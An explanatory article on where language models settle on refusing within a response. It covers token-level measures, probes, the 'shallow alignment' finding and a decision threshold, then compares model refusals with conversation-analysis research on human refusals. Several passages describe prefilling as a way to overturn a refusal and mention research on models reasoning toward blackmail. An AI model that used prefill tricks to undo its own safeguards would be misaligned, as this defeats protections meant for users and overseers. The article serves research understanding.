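# Where in a response a language model decides to refuse, and whether that decision can be spread out

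## What does it mean to say where a model decides to refuse?

A refusal is a response in which a chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Llama, declines a user's request. Developers train these models to refuse requests that could lead to harm, and the refusals tend to open with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". Because of this pattern, researchers have asked where in a response a model decides to refuse, and whether training could spread that decision over the whole response rather than leave it at the start.

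### How a chat model writes

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model selects one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so every token depends on the prompt and all the text so far. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model cannot delete what it has written, so if a response has begun badly, the model can only correct it in the tokens that follow.

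Chat only adds formatting to this process. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that chat models, like all models of this type, continue a sequence of tokens. A chat template turns the messages of a conversation into one such sequence, with control tokens to mark who wrote what. In Llama 3, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the prompt always ends with the user's last message followed by the assistant header, a few tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. The next token is the first of the response. For harmful requests, one token is often far more likely than the others to come first. In *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building dialogue systems, Llama 3 8B gave the token "I" an average probability of 0.95. For harmless requests, the most likely first token, "Here", averaged only 0.26.

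The same mechanics allow prefilling, in which whoever controls the software writes the first part of the response and the model continues from there as it would continue its own words.

Developers build a chat model in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. Further training, to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, produces the aligned model. Researchers can then ask at which positions the second stage changed the predictions, and they measure the change with KL divergence. For each possible next token *w*, take the aligned model's probability, multiply it by the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and add up the results:

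D(aligned ‖ base) = Σ p_aligned(w) · ln [ p_aligned(w) / p_base(w) ]

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "I" and "Sure". The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If, later in the response, the aligned model splits two candidates 0.6 to 0.4 and the base model splits them evenly, the divergence is only 0.02. Identical predictions give zero. The order of the models matters, so swapping them in the first case gives 1.36.

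Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, computed this divergence at each token of harmful answers. They call alignment "shallow" when safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. A high divergence shows that training changed the prediction at that position, but not necessarily that the change matters for refusal, since a new preference for "Certainly" over "Sure" would also raise it.

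### Positions, layers and probes

Each token passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a small chat model. At each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for that token, called activations, which the next layer uses to compute its own. Specifying a place in a model therefore requires both a position in the text and a layer. "Late" can mean the two-hundredth token of a response or the last layer at its first token, and findings about one are weak evidence about the other.

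In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) report a finding about layers. They studied 17 refusals beginning "I'm sorry, but I" from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. At each layer, they checked which token the model would predict if that layer were the last. "Sorry" became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23 in every case. These predictions are all for a single position, the third token of the response, and the researchers add that the finding does not identify the point that causes the refusal.

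The two coordinates interact. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), researchers added a signal associated with harmful requests to a multilingual model's activations at layer 10. Adding it in a single pass made refusal words more probable at that layer, but the effect had vanished by layer 18. When they added the signal again at every generated token, refusals came back, with a recovery score of 0.65. In that model, at least, refusal built up over successive tokens.

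To find out what activations contain, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the activations, such as whether the response will be a refusal. Researchers can easily read too much into a probe's success. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested models on puzzles with several candidate answers, using activations from just before the written reasoning named a wrong candidate. A probe on Qwen3.5-4B identified the name about to appear 96.6% of the time. A probe of the same design, trained to predict the final answer from the same activations, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from chance. The final answer became easy to read only right before the model wrote it. A probe that detects refusal one token before "I can't" may likewise be detecting the upcoming words rather than a settled outcome. The paper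 found the reverse in a different model on exam questions, where the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate.

A signal that can be read from a model's activations doesn't necessarily control its behaviour. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), a study of emotion in multimodal models, probes worked best at layer 27, but altering the activations had the most effect at layer 19. In other cases, the readable signal does control behaviour. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used a probe to recover a model's final answer from its activations before it had written any reasoning, and pushing the activations along the probe's direction made the model change its answer. An intervention of this kind is the only way to distinguish the two cases.

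### Three meanings of "where"

The plainest meaning is the *marker position*, which is where the refusal marker appears in the response. The marker is the phrase that signals that the model will not carry out the request, and it usually comes near the start. Howard and colleagues examined 8,512 refusals by seven models and found only 31 that opened as if complying and declined later, typically after an offer to help with something related. In those 31, the refusal began a median of 22 tokens into the response. Some refusals have no marker. For example, a model may open by calling the use of stolen card data illegal and unethical, then withhold the instructions without saying that it won't give them.

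The *prediction point* is the earliest place at which an observer could have forecast the outcome. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) tried to forecast the type of response using only the probabilities a model assigns to its possible first tokens, before it has written anything. On about 3,000 chats, their classifier identified refusals almost perfectly, scoring between 0.987 and 0.999 out of 1 across seven models. These scores somewhat overstate how well the method predicts refusals, because chats were labelled as refusals when they ended in a harmful request, so the classifier may partly have recognised harmful requests. A smaller test partly addresses this problem. They asked for a Black Forest cake recipe with and without an instruction forbidding the assistant to give one, and the instruction alone moved the first-token probabilities towards those seen in refusals.

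Finally, a *turning point* is a position where changing the text changes the outcome. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for turning points by replacing each token of a response in turn with other probable tokens, letting the model finish the text many times from each replacement, and comparing the outcomes. For example, if a model is asked for the British head of state and has written "The current year is", it will answer Queen Elizabeth if the next token is 2021 and King Charles if it is 2024. They also found turning points in GPT-3.5 at unexpected places such as punctuation marks.

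Uncertainty about the next token is a poor substitute for this test, because many uncertain positions offer only a choice between equivalent wordings, such as "company" and "company's" (*Reasoning Pattern Matters*, 2025). The kind of replacement also matters, since an edit may fail just because it was poorly made. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail into models' reasoning about a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the outcome, while sentences of similar meaning that the model had generated at that point often had a large one.

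The three can differ, as in this invented example. A bookshop's chat assistant has instructions not to give away endings. A customer asks how a mystery novel ends, and the assistant replies: "It is a lovely book for a wet weekend. The last chapter surprised most of its readers, but I can't tell you how it ends." If each word counts as one token, the refusal marker, "I can't", begins at token 19.

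Suppose the same prompt is run many times and every response begins with the same twelve words. At word 13 the model writes "surprised" with probability 0.9, and 99 in 100 of those responses keep the ending secret. With probability 0.1 it writes "reveals", and only 10 in 100 of those do. Overall, about 90% of responses keep the secret (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.901). An observer who predicts a refusal before the first word will therefore be right about nine times in ten, even though the outcome still depends on word 13 and the customer learns of it only at word 19. An observer who requires 95% accuracy has to wait for word 13, so a prediction point means little unless the required accuracy is also given.

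### Whether a model "decides" anything

The word "decide" suggests weighing reasons and reaching a verdict. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) observe that a chat model that writes no chain of thought has no chance to deliberate, because its first tokens are already its reply. They conclude that such a model must decide at the boundary between prompt and response.

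Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, raises a problem with saying that a model has made a hidden choice. The tokens so far fix the model's internal state, which fixes the scores of the possible next tokens. The software selects a token only after that. Suppose a user asks a model to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number. If every step before the last is greedy and only the final answer involves sampling, the answer can differ from run to run even though the state before it was identical, so the model had not already settled on a particular number.

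The same reasoning applies to refusal. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts produced different verdicts (refusal, partial compliance or compliance) in different runs. When the temperature was fixed at 1.0 and only the seed varied, 13% to 24% still did. Some of this is noise from the hardware and the automatic judge, since 5% to 12% of prompts changed verdict even under greedy decoding. But where the seed did change the outcome, the model's state at the end of the prompt cannot have determined it. Most prompts got the same verdict in every run, and for those it seems reasonable to say that the model decides before the first token.

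We can define the outcome as decided, without appealing to the model's psychology, when further sampling rarely changes it. Let *q*(*t*) be the probability that the finished response is a refusal if the model continues from the first *t* tokens. The outcome is decided at depth *t* once *q* is close enough to 0 or 1 to pass a threshold the researcher has stated, and stays there. In the bookshop example, *q* is 0.90 up to word 12 and 0.99 after "surprised", so with a threshold of 0.95 the refusal is decided at word 13, six words before the customer reads "I can't".

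The value of *q* before a token is the average of its possible values after that token, each weighted by the token's probability. A high *q* therefore seldom falls far. If *q* is 0.98, the chance that it falls to 0.5 or below at any later point is at most 0.02/0.5, or 4%. This bound holds only for tokens that the model samples itself, at the same temperature. Prefilling can insert tokens that the model would almost never sample, so a refusal that is decided in this sense can still be easy to overturn this way.

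Measuring *q* takes many samples. Yamaguchi and colleagues drew ten completions from each starting point and averaged over 32 prompts. For a single prompt, ten refusals out of ten are still compatible with a true compliance rate as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that repeating a greedy run from the middle does not help, because it must reproduce the same text. For yes-or-no arithmetic questions, they instead computed the model's preference from its probabilities at every token. They counted the model as committed from the first token after which the eventual answer stayed ahead by a set margin. On average, this point came 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared.

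A model's text can sound undecided long after the outcome is settled. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that when a model reasons about mathematics, a single sentence often settles the answer, and the hedging and rechecking that follow have little effect. Corrupting a fifth of the numbers in the text up to that sentence left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the later text was corrupted in the same way. These experiments tested answers rather than refusals.

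### What "spread out" could mean

A refusal could have hedges, reasons and markers spread throughout the response as a matter of style, even if the outcome was fixed at the first token.

It could also mean that a signal of harm stays readable at every point in the response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that when researchers insert the assistant header again in the middle of a harmful response, the activations on the header's tokens clearly separate harmful from harmless text, even far into the response. A monitor could use this signal, but the signal might not affect which token the model produces next.

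In the most demanding sense, the outcome could still change however much the model had already written. Taken literally, this is not wholly desirable, because a refusal could then turn into compliance at any depth. In a more useful version, *q* should stay near 1 once a refusal has begun, but should not fall to 0 once a harmful answer has begun, whether by chance or through prefilling.

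## How do people put a refusal together in conversation?

When people turn down an invitation, hedges and reasons usually run through the whole reply, and the refusal itself comes late or not at all. Most of what researchers know about this comes from conversation analysis, which grew out of Harvey Sacks's work in the 1960s. Conversation analysts record ordinary talk, such as phone calls and dinners, and transcribe it down to the breaths and the tenths of a second between turns. They then look at how each speaker reacts to what the other has just said, rather than trying to establish what anyone privately intended. If the person who made a request treats the reply as a refusal, that is the evidence that it worked as one.

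### Paired actions and preference

Much of conversation consists of paired actions, in which one person's action calls for a particular kind of reply. An invitation calls for an acceptance or a refusal, and a request calls for it to be granted or turned down. Conversation analysts call these adjacency pairs. In an example from *Preference Organization* (Pillet-Shore, 2017), Nina offers her nephew Charles a cup of coffee shortly after he arrives at her house. Her offer obliges him to respond to it immediately, and "I love you too" would not count as a response. Charles says yes before she has finished speaking.

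Accepting an offer helps the activity along and affirms the relationship, while declining it blocks the activity and can embarrass both people. People therefore tend to accept quickly and simply, but decline with delays, softening and explanations. Conversation analysts call accepting the preferred answer and declining the dispreferred one. These terms describe how people organise talk, regardless of what they want. Schegloff points out in *On an Actual Virtual Servo-Mechanism for Guessing Bad News* (1988) that people can decline an invitation with every sign of reluctance even if they are delighted to have an excuse.

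The preferred answer depends on what the first speaker is doing. If someone says "I'm a terrible cook", the preferred response is to disagree, because agreeing would endorse the criticism. Anita Pomerantz described this reversal of the usual preference for agreement in 1978. The preferred response to an offer is usually to accept, but Schegloff suggests that it may be to refuse when a second helping of dessert is first offered. Wording also matters. In Sacks's analysis, the preferred answer is yes to "You're going, aren't you?" and no to "You're not going, are you?"

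Researchers have used "preference" in more than one sense. Sacks mostly treated it as a property of the sequence, so after a question worded to invite a yes, "no" is dispreferred however the other person says it. Pomerantz put more weight on delivery. In her usage, a speaker can give a refusal "as a dispreferred", with hesitation and excuses, or give the same refusal without them.

One of Schegloff's examples shows that a dispreferred response can have the quick delivery of a preferred one. Bee and Ava, who were at college together until Bee transferred, are talking on the phone after a long break. Bee asks whether Ava has run into anyone from the English department whom Bee would know. Ava immediately says she doesn't think so, though a follow-up question brings out that there was someone. Her answer is dispreferred in this sequence because Bee was proposing a shared topic and Ava dropped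 it without pausing to think.

Schegloff concludes that analysts need both senses. He also cites a 1988 paper by Jack Bilmes, who distinguishes further senses and emphasizes an early usage, attributed to Sacks, that differs substantially from what later researchers meant. The ambiguity affects the common claim that people delay dispreferred responses. If "dispreferred" refers to rejections, researchers can use recordings to check the claim, but if it refers to a style of delivery that includes delay, the claim is partly true by definition.

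### The parts of a declined invitation

Conversation analysts have used the same phone call to illustrate refusals since at least 1979, when J. Maxwell Atkinson and Paul Drew discussed it. The names of the two women vary between publications; *The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) calls them Rose and Bea. When Rose asks why Bea doesn't come and see her sometimes, Bea says "I would like to" before Rose has finished. Elsewhere in the call, Rose invites Bea over for a cup of coffee that morning, and Bea takes about thirty words to decline.

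A typical refusal starts with a gap. This one has little silence because Bea makes her first sound, a breathy laugh, 151 milliseconds after Rose stops talking. But Kendrick and Torreira found that 767 milliseconds pass before she begins her main sentence. Breath and a preface fill most of that time.

The preface is "Well", and "uh" and "um" are also common. These words carry almost no content, but a "well" at the start of a reply is a sign to the listener that a straightforward answer is probably not coming.

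The speaker next expresses appreciation, as in "that's awfully sweet of you". An apology or a token agreement can serve the same purpose. Kitzinger and Frith (1999), in *Just Say No?*, call these palliatives because they ease the pain of the refusal. Sometimes a palliative is enough by itself. In an example they cite, someone invited to lunch paused briefly, then said only that the inviter was "real sweet", followed by an "uhm". The inviter then asked whether the person had other plans.

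Bea doesn't begin to decline until the seventh word of her reply, not counting the opening laugh, when she says "I don't think I can make it this morning". She softens this in several ways. "I don't think" makes the refusal sound uncertain, although nothing suggests it is negotiable. She uses "can" to present herself as unable rather than unwilling to come, and "this morning" leaves other mornings open.

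A speaker can also leave out the rejection. In a call that Schegloff analyses, Vicky invites Karen to come over and watch a play on television. After 0.3 seconds of silence, Karen asks which play it is. Vicky confirms the title, another 0.3 seconds pass, and Karen says that her mother has just asked her to watch it with her. Vicky has to infer that Karen isn't coming, because Karen never says so.

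The last part is the account, the reason a speaker gives for not doing what the other person asked. Bea explains that she is running an ad in the paper and has to stay near the phone, which before mobile phones meant staying at home. Most accounts have what Pillet-Shore calls a "no fault" quality. The speaker blames circumstances, so neither the invitation nor the friendship appears to be the problem.

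How speakers delay a rejection within a sentence depends partly on their language. Japanese speakers can postpone it by rearranging the main parts of the sentence. Tanaka (2008) shows in *Delaying dispreferred responses in English* that English word order leaves less room for this. English speakers instead put optional material first, as in "If it were any other weekend, I'd come", or use a construction with "is" that puts the important part last, as in "What worries me is the drive".

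### How long people wait

Textbooks generally say that rejections come later than acceptances, but for a long time the evidence was mainly single cases and small collections. Kendrick and Torreira tested the claim on 195 replies to requests, offers, invitations, proposals and suggestions, taken from 185 recorded phone calls. They counted a reply as an acceptance if any part of it accepted, and otherwise as a rejection, which gave them 123 acceptances and 72 rejections.

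As the textbooks say, these prefaces were more common in rejections than in acceptances. "Well" began 29% of rejections and 5% of acceptances, while "um" or "uhm" began 19% of rejections and 6% of acceptances. Audible in-breaths were also much more common before rejections. The probability that a reply was a rejection was 0.78 when it began with "well" and 0.21 when it began with none of these features.

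The results for silence were more surprising, and they depended on where the researchers stopped the clock:

- Up to the first sound of any kind, the most common delay was about 50 milliseconds *shorter* for rejections than for acceptances. People about to reject something often breathe in first, and they can do so while the other person is still finishing.
- Up to the first word or particle, including "well", the most common delay was about 250 milliseconds for both.
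- Up to the first word after any "well" or "um", it was about 600 milliseconds for rejections and 300 for acceptances.

Most rejections therefore begin about as promptly as acceptances do, but the substance of the reply comes later because speakers put breaths and prefaces before it.

Kendrick and Torreira then asked whether delay is associated with the action (accepting or rejecting) or with how the speaker phrases the reply. They separated qualified acceptances, such as "Yes, as far as I know", and flat rejections, which include an explicit "no" or similar and nothing to soften it. To avoid circularity, they ignored timing and opening particles when sorting the replies. The times below are measured to the first word or particle, and a negative value means the reply began before the other person had finished.

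| Type of reply | Number | Most common delay | Late replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain acceptance | 87 | 275 ms | 2.3% after 700 ms |
| Qualified acceptance | 36 | 500 ms | 25% after 700 ms |
| Other rejection, usually softened | 54 | 325 ms | 31.5% after 700 ms |
| Flat rejection | 18 | −50 ms | None after 800 ms |

How long people take to answer is tied more closely to how they put the answer together than to whether they say yes or no. They are slow to give a hesitant yes and very quick to give a blunt no. The blunt refusals are few, but some show why a speaker might choose bluntness. In one call, Leslie offers Joy some frozen fruit as a small recompense for a favour. Joy starts to refuse before Leslie has finished, exclaiming "for goodness sake" and saying that she doesn't want anything. Hesitating would have suggested that she had done the favour for a reward, so it was friendlier to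 refuse abruptly.

A long silence is a better sign of a complicated answer than of a rejection. Going by the percentages, 18 rejections and 11 acceptances began after 700 milliseconds. Rejections made up 62% of these late replies, compared with 37% of the whole sample, but about nine in ten of the late replies were either qualified acceptances or rejections that were not flat. The data also don't show whether a pause is a warning to the listener or just time the speaker needs to plan a more complicated sentence.

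Written messages show a similar pattern over a longer timescale. Rendle-Short (2015), in *Dispreferred responses when texting*, studied 329 texting interactions. When the reply to a request or invitation took more than a minute, it was much more likely to be a "no" than a "yes" (p < 0.001). The tendency to delay a refusal therefore doesn't depend on the other person hearing an in-breath or an "um". Part of the delay may just be typing time, since a refusal with an apology and a reason takes longer to type than "sure".

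Answers to ordinary questions fit the textbook picture less well. Tanya Stivers and colleagues (2009) reported average delays of about 75 milliseconds before "yes" answers and 400 before "no" answers. Kendrick and Torreira warn that a minority of very slow answers could have produced this difference in the averages. Robinson (2020), in *Revisiting Preference Organization in Context*, proposed that researchers had been sorting the answers wrongly. He examined 249 positively worded yes-or-no questions from videotaped conversations, all asked by people who wanted information they mostly lacked. He found three kinds of answer instead of two: an unconditional yes, an unconditional no, and a conditional answer of the "it depends" kind.

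Robinson compared how long people took to answer, when their eyes shifted and what they did just before speaking. On these measures, a plain no did not seem to be dispreferred relative to a plain yes, but conditional answers did. This makes sense if people hesitate because of an answer's social consequences. Someone who asks whether the library opens on Sundays loses no face on hearing that it doesn't. People hesitate over "no" when it turns somebody down, but the word alone does not seem to make them hesitate. Heritage and Robinson (2026), in *On the perimeter of preference*, return to low-stakes yes-or-no questions and consider response timing alongside the risk to the relationship.

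### What a delay makes possible

A slow refusal gives the first speaker time to act before hearing it. In a much-cited example from Pomerantz, one person asks whether a place has a good cook. The other says nothing for 1.7 seconds, so the first asks, "Nothing special?" The new question is worded so that the reply, "No", agrees with the first speaker instead of disappointing them.

Davidson (1984) studied what people do when an invitation, offer or request seems likely to be rejected. They often make a new attempt that deals with a possible obstacle, which she called a subsequent version. In one of her examples, which Kitzinger and Frith reproduce, a speaker tells some guests that they can both stay. Nobody answers for 0.4 seconds, and the speaker adds that there is plenty of room. In another, someone offers to show a friend some things on a computer, gets no immediate answer, and expands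 the offer to include programming lessons. The friend pauses for 0.6 seconds and expresses doubt about wanting to get "all that involved". When the first speaker replies that it's really interesting, the two are already negotiating over a refusal that neither has stated.

The other person may accept the revised offer, or the first speaker may withdraw it and spare them both the refusal. Delaying a rejection therefore makes it less likely to occur, as Pillet-Shore explains. Kendrick and Torreira excluded 33 such exchanges from their measurements because there was no single gap to time. In these, the first speaker added something after a gap, or the two speakers exchanged a further question and answer before the reply. Their figures therefore cover only replies that came without further negotiation, and may understate how long people put off a rejection.

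Experiments confirm that listeners notice such gaps. Felicia Roberts and colleagues played people simulated phone calls in which one speaker agreed to a request after a gap of 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. Listeners judged the speaker less willing as the gap grew. In a later version with gaps from 200 to 1,200 milliseconds, ratings stayed about the same up to 700 milliseconds and fell between 700 and 800, close to where rejections begin to outnumber acceptances in the phone calls. But the listeners gave their ratings after hearing the speaker agree, so the experiments don't show that they could predict a refusal from the silence.

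The speed of a "no" can convey information. Schegloff analysed a dinner at which Vivian and Shane have bad news about dessert, which is that it's oatmeal cookies, and their guests try to guess the news. When Mike guesses that Shane forgot dessert, Vivian breaks off her own sentence to reject this with three rapid noes. Mike then guesses Jell-O, which he clearly dislikes but which is better than nothing, and Vivian's noes are slower and less emphatic. When Nancy guesses Fig Newtons, the hosts take even longer to say no, and they admit that Shane had considered them.

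Every guess was wrong, but each was more optimistic than the last. Schegloff proposes that the guesser can infer from a quick rejection that the truth is better than the guess, and from a delayed one that it is worse. He presents this as a conjecture from a single case, though he found a second conversation that fits. In it, Hyla tells her friend Nancy that she has done a terrible thing, and Nancy guesses that Hyla phoned Sim, a man she dates. Hyla waits 0.4 seconds before saying no. Nancy soon correctly guesses Richard, who had promised to contact Hyla first.

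### Refusals without the word "no"

Bea and Karen both declined without saying "no", and this appears to be normal. Kitzinger and Frith cite a study by Anthony Wootton of more than 100 requests that four-year-olds in Aberdeen made at home. Even parents refusing their own children often avoided saying "no", and they generally used the same delays, softening and reasons that adults use with each other.

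Kitzinger and Frith applied these findings to programmes that aim to prevent date rape by teaching young women to "just say no", clearly and without giving reasons. They held focus groups with 58 female school and university students. Many of the women said that a bare no would feel rude, arrogant or foolish, and recommended compliments and excuses instead, especially excuses that presented them as unable rather than unwilling. Kitzinger and Frith argue that these women were describing the ordinary way to refuse anything, and that people can be expected to understand it. They say the advice does harm because it implies that any other refusal leaves room for reasonable doubt. On their view, a man who says he didn't understand is claiming not to recognise a way of refusing that he uses himself elsewhere.

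The evidence for this argument is indirect. Women talked about refusals in the focus groups, and Kitzinger and Frith knew of no research that had used recordings of actual sexual refusals. They base their claim that people understand such refusals on how people respond to invitations and requests in other settings. This inference is reasonable, since the women described the same components that appear in recordings from those settings, but the groups included no men, so they couldn't test what men understand.

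Later measurements qualify some of Kitzinger and Frith's smaller claims. They write that listeners often take a pause of no more than two-tenths of a second as a refusal in itself, but Kendrick and Torreira found that gaps this short are normal before acceptances. A weak or late "yes" is also harder to interpret than Kitzinger and Frith suggest. They describe a speaker who asks someone to make a phone call that night, gets a "yeah", and after a brief pause says "please", as if the answer had been no. But 36 of the 123 acceptances in Kendrick and Torreira's study were qualified, and in most of these the person accepting showed some commitment to the plan.

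Even trained observers find it hard to tell an acceptance from a refusal. In one call, Emma offers to come down and help Margy after she has had her soup and salad. Margy is silent for a full second, says "well", pauses again, and says "okay" in a low, flat voice. Kendrick and Torreira count this as an acceptance because it contains the word "okay", but Emma responds by asking whether the work has to be done now.

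## Do language models refuse in the same shape as people?

Chat models mostly structure their refusals differently from people. They refuse early and plainly, and give reasons afterwards, if at all. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classified 3,200 responses to harmful requests with a scheme adapted from research on human refusals, which allows a detailed comparison with people.

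### A coding scheme for refusals

The researchers gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. Of these, 132 came from SORRY-Bench, a test set for refusals, and 68 were real users' messages to chatbots. The prompts covered 14 kinds of harm, including violent crime, defamation and risky professional advice. The models came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and Qwen families, and four of them appear twice, once with written reasoning and once without.

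The scheme has three layers. The first records whether the response did all, part or none of what the user asked. Coders had to ignore any statement in the response about what it was doing, because a response can include a refusal followed by the requested material. The second layer records the reason given for refusing, if any: a lack of ability, the model's rules, or the harm or wrongness of the request.

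The third layer covers wording. A refusal is explicit if it directly negates the requested action, as in "I can't help with that". It is implicit if the reader has to infer it, or if the marker is weaker, as in "I don't feel comfortable". Coders also looked for apologies, hedges, praise, criticism, offers of other help, and an "explanatory preface", meaning material about the specific request that comes before the refusal marker.

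Under these rules, Bea's refusal of coffee, "I don't think I can make it this morning," is an implicit refusal with a hedge, and the compliment before it would probably count as praise. She gives no explanatory preface, because she mentions her newspaper ad only after declining.

Two of the researchers independently coded 100 responses, 77 of which were refusals. They agreed on every label in the first two layers and nearly every label in the third. The team checked GPT-5.5's labels against the human ones, then used it to code all 3,200 responses.

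### What the refusals contained

The models refused in 2,461 cases, or 77%, and complied at least partly in 21%. In most of the rest, the provider's filter blocked the response, so the user got no text. The percentages that follow are shares of the 2,461 refusals.

About 90% of the refusals were explicit, and none contained a hedge. About 3% had an explanatory preface. Gemini 2.5 Pro (13%) and Claude Sonnet 3.7 (12%) used prefaces most often, while GPT-5, Grok 4.20 and Llama 3.1 8B used none.

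The 3% figure is the least reliable of these. The two human coders agreed perfectly about which refusals had a preface, but GPT-5.5's agreement with them had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.552, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The team also tried Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge, and its kappa was −0.019. Kappa understates how well both models agreed with the humans because prefaces are so rare. The humans found just two among the 72 refusals that they and Claude Opus 4.8 both coded, so a judge that never reported a preface would have matched them on 70 and still had a kappa of zero.

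GPT-5.5 disagreed with the human coders on 3 of 77 refusals, an error rate about as large as the share of prefaces it was measuring. The true share could well be half or double the reported one, but it can't be anywhere near half of all refusals, because the human coders also found hardly any prefaces.

The definition leaves out some refusals that resemble human ones. A preface has to come before a refusal marker, so a response that gives only reasons has no preface. In one of the study's training examples for coders, a user asks how to bypass the thermal protection on a commercial coffee roaster. The model advises strongly against it and starts describing the dangers, without stating that it won't help. This resembles Karen's refusal to watch the play, which also consisted only of a reason. The 10% of refusals coded as implicit include both responses like these and refusals with weak markers,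 and the study doesn't separate the two. The Qwen models had the most implicit refusals, between 22% and 34%.

Most refusals (70%) gave the harm or wrongness of the request as their reason. Another 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% a lack of ability. Refusals without reasons came mainly from three older models. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and 72% of those read "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request."

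OpenAI and Anthropic models have largely stopped apologising when they refuse. Their models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, and those from early 2026 in 0–4%. At OpenAI, the rate fell from 94% in GPT-4o to 40% in GPT-5 and 4% in GPT-5.3. Other developers' models follow this trend less closely. The two Llama 3.1 models, which are also older, apologised in 0% of refusals, while Qwen3-32B apologised in 61%.

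Newer models apologize less when they refuse, but they more often give reasons and offer alternatives. GPT-5.3 gave an ethical reason in 87% of its refusals, compared with 8% for GPT-4o, and offered some other help in 85%, compared with 4%. Newer refusals therefore contain more of the parts found in human ones, but these added parts rarely come before the refusal marker.

The models also criticised the user's request far more often than they sympathised with the user. In most models, 55% to 91% of refusals described the request as wrong, for instance as illegal or inappropriate. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, reached a similar conclusion through a linguistic analysis of how chatbots express moral values when they refuse. In her account, the refusals begin apologetically but then make the matter seem more serious, with advice about what is "important"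 and "not appropriate".

These results seem stable. When Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 13 of the models and a partly different set of 262 prompts, the rates of the features differed by 3.4 percentage points on average. The models' refusals are probably blunt and unhedged because of how developers trained them to refuse, not because the models can't write politely. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) found that models produce polite language well enough for human evaluators to prefer it.

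### Person and model side by side

Fang and Zhao (2026), in *A closer look at explanations in refusals*, asked 100 Chinese university students to write refusals to eight imagined requests, such as a boss wanting extra hours or a classmate wanting to borrow notes. In 64% of their 777 explanations, the students blamed something they couldn't control, such as a sick relative or a broken bike. In another 19%, they cited their own choice or priorities, and the rest were vague, like "I'm busy". They appealed to a right to refuse, such as the limits on overtime in labour law, in only 25 of the 777.

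People therefore tend to cite their circumstances when they refuse, while models tend to cite a problem with the request. The women in Kitzinger and Frith's focus groups also preferred to present themselves as unable rather than unwilling, and inability was the reason the models gave least often.

The table compares refusals by language models and people part by part. The model percentages are from Li and colleagues, and the human column is based on recorded conversations except where it mentions the written study.

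| Part of the refusal | People, ordinary requests and invitations | Models, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Often filled with a breath; a long one suggests a complicated answer | No conversational equivalent |
| Material before the refusal | "Well", "um", appreciation, sometimes the reason itself | Apology in 0–94% of refusals, depending on the model; explanation in about 3% |
| The refusal | Usually softened and sometimes left out; about a quarter are flat | Explicit in 90%, hedged in none |
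| Reason | Usually circumstances; beyond the speaker's control in 64% of written explanations | Harm or wrongness of the request in 70%; none in 23% |
| Alternatives | Often come from the person who asked, as a revised offer | Offered in 55% and actually provided in 39% |

The human column describes a tendency with many exceptions. CARLA, a language research centre at the University of Minnesota, tells language teachers that direct refusals are rare and that people seldom use "no" or "I can't". But the recorded English phone calls include flat rejections, and a plain "no" made up 25% of dispreferred responses in the Dutch calls used for *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*.

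People also don't always put the reason first. Bea declined and then explained. One student told a teacher that the timing clashed with a part-time job, so they probably couldn't help, but another began with "I can't join this project" and then mentioned an exam. In speech, refusals usually start with a delay and some softening.

### How far the comparison holds

The two columns describe answers to very different requests. Nobody in the human studies was asking for help with a violent crime, and Li and colleagues did not ask people to respond to their 200 prompts. Someone who received such a request might well answer bluntly and call it wrong. Some of the gap between 64% blaming circumstances and 70% blaming the request must come from the requests themselves, but we can't tell how much without a human baseline for harmful requests. The difference in requests can't explain the missing apologies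 in newer models, because older models apologised in response to the same prompts.

Timing also means something different in a chat. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* quotes a phone call in which a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday. After two seconds of silence, he answers his own question with "Probably not". A chatbot's user can't infer a "no" from a wait, because the wait depends largely on the length of the prompt and how busy the servers are. A model that writes its answer directly does the same amount of computation to start a refusal with "I" as to start an answer with "Here". It could write "well" or "um" first, but these would only imitate a delay.

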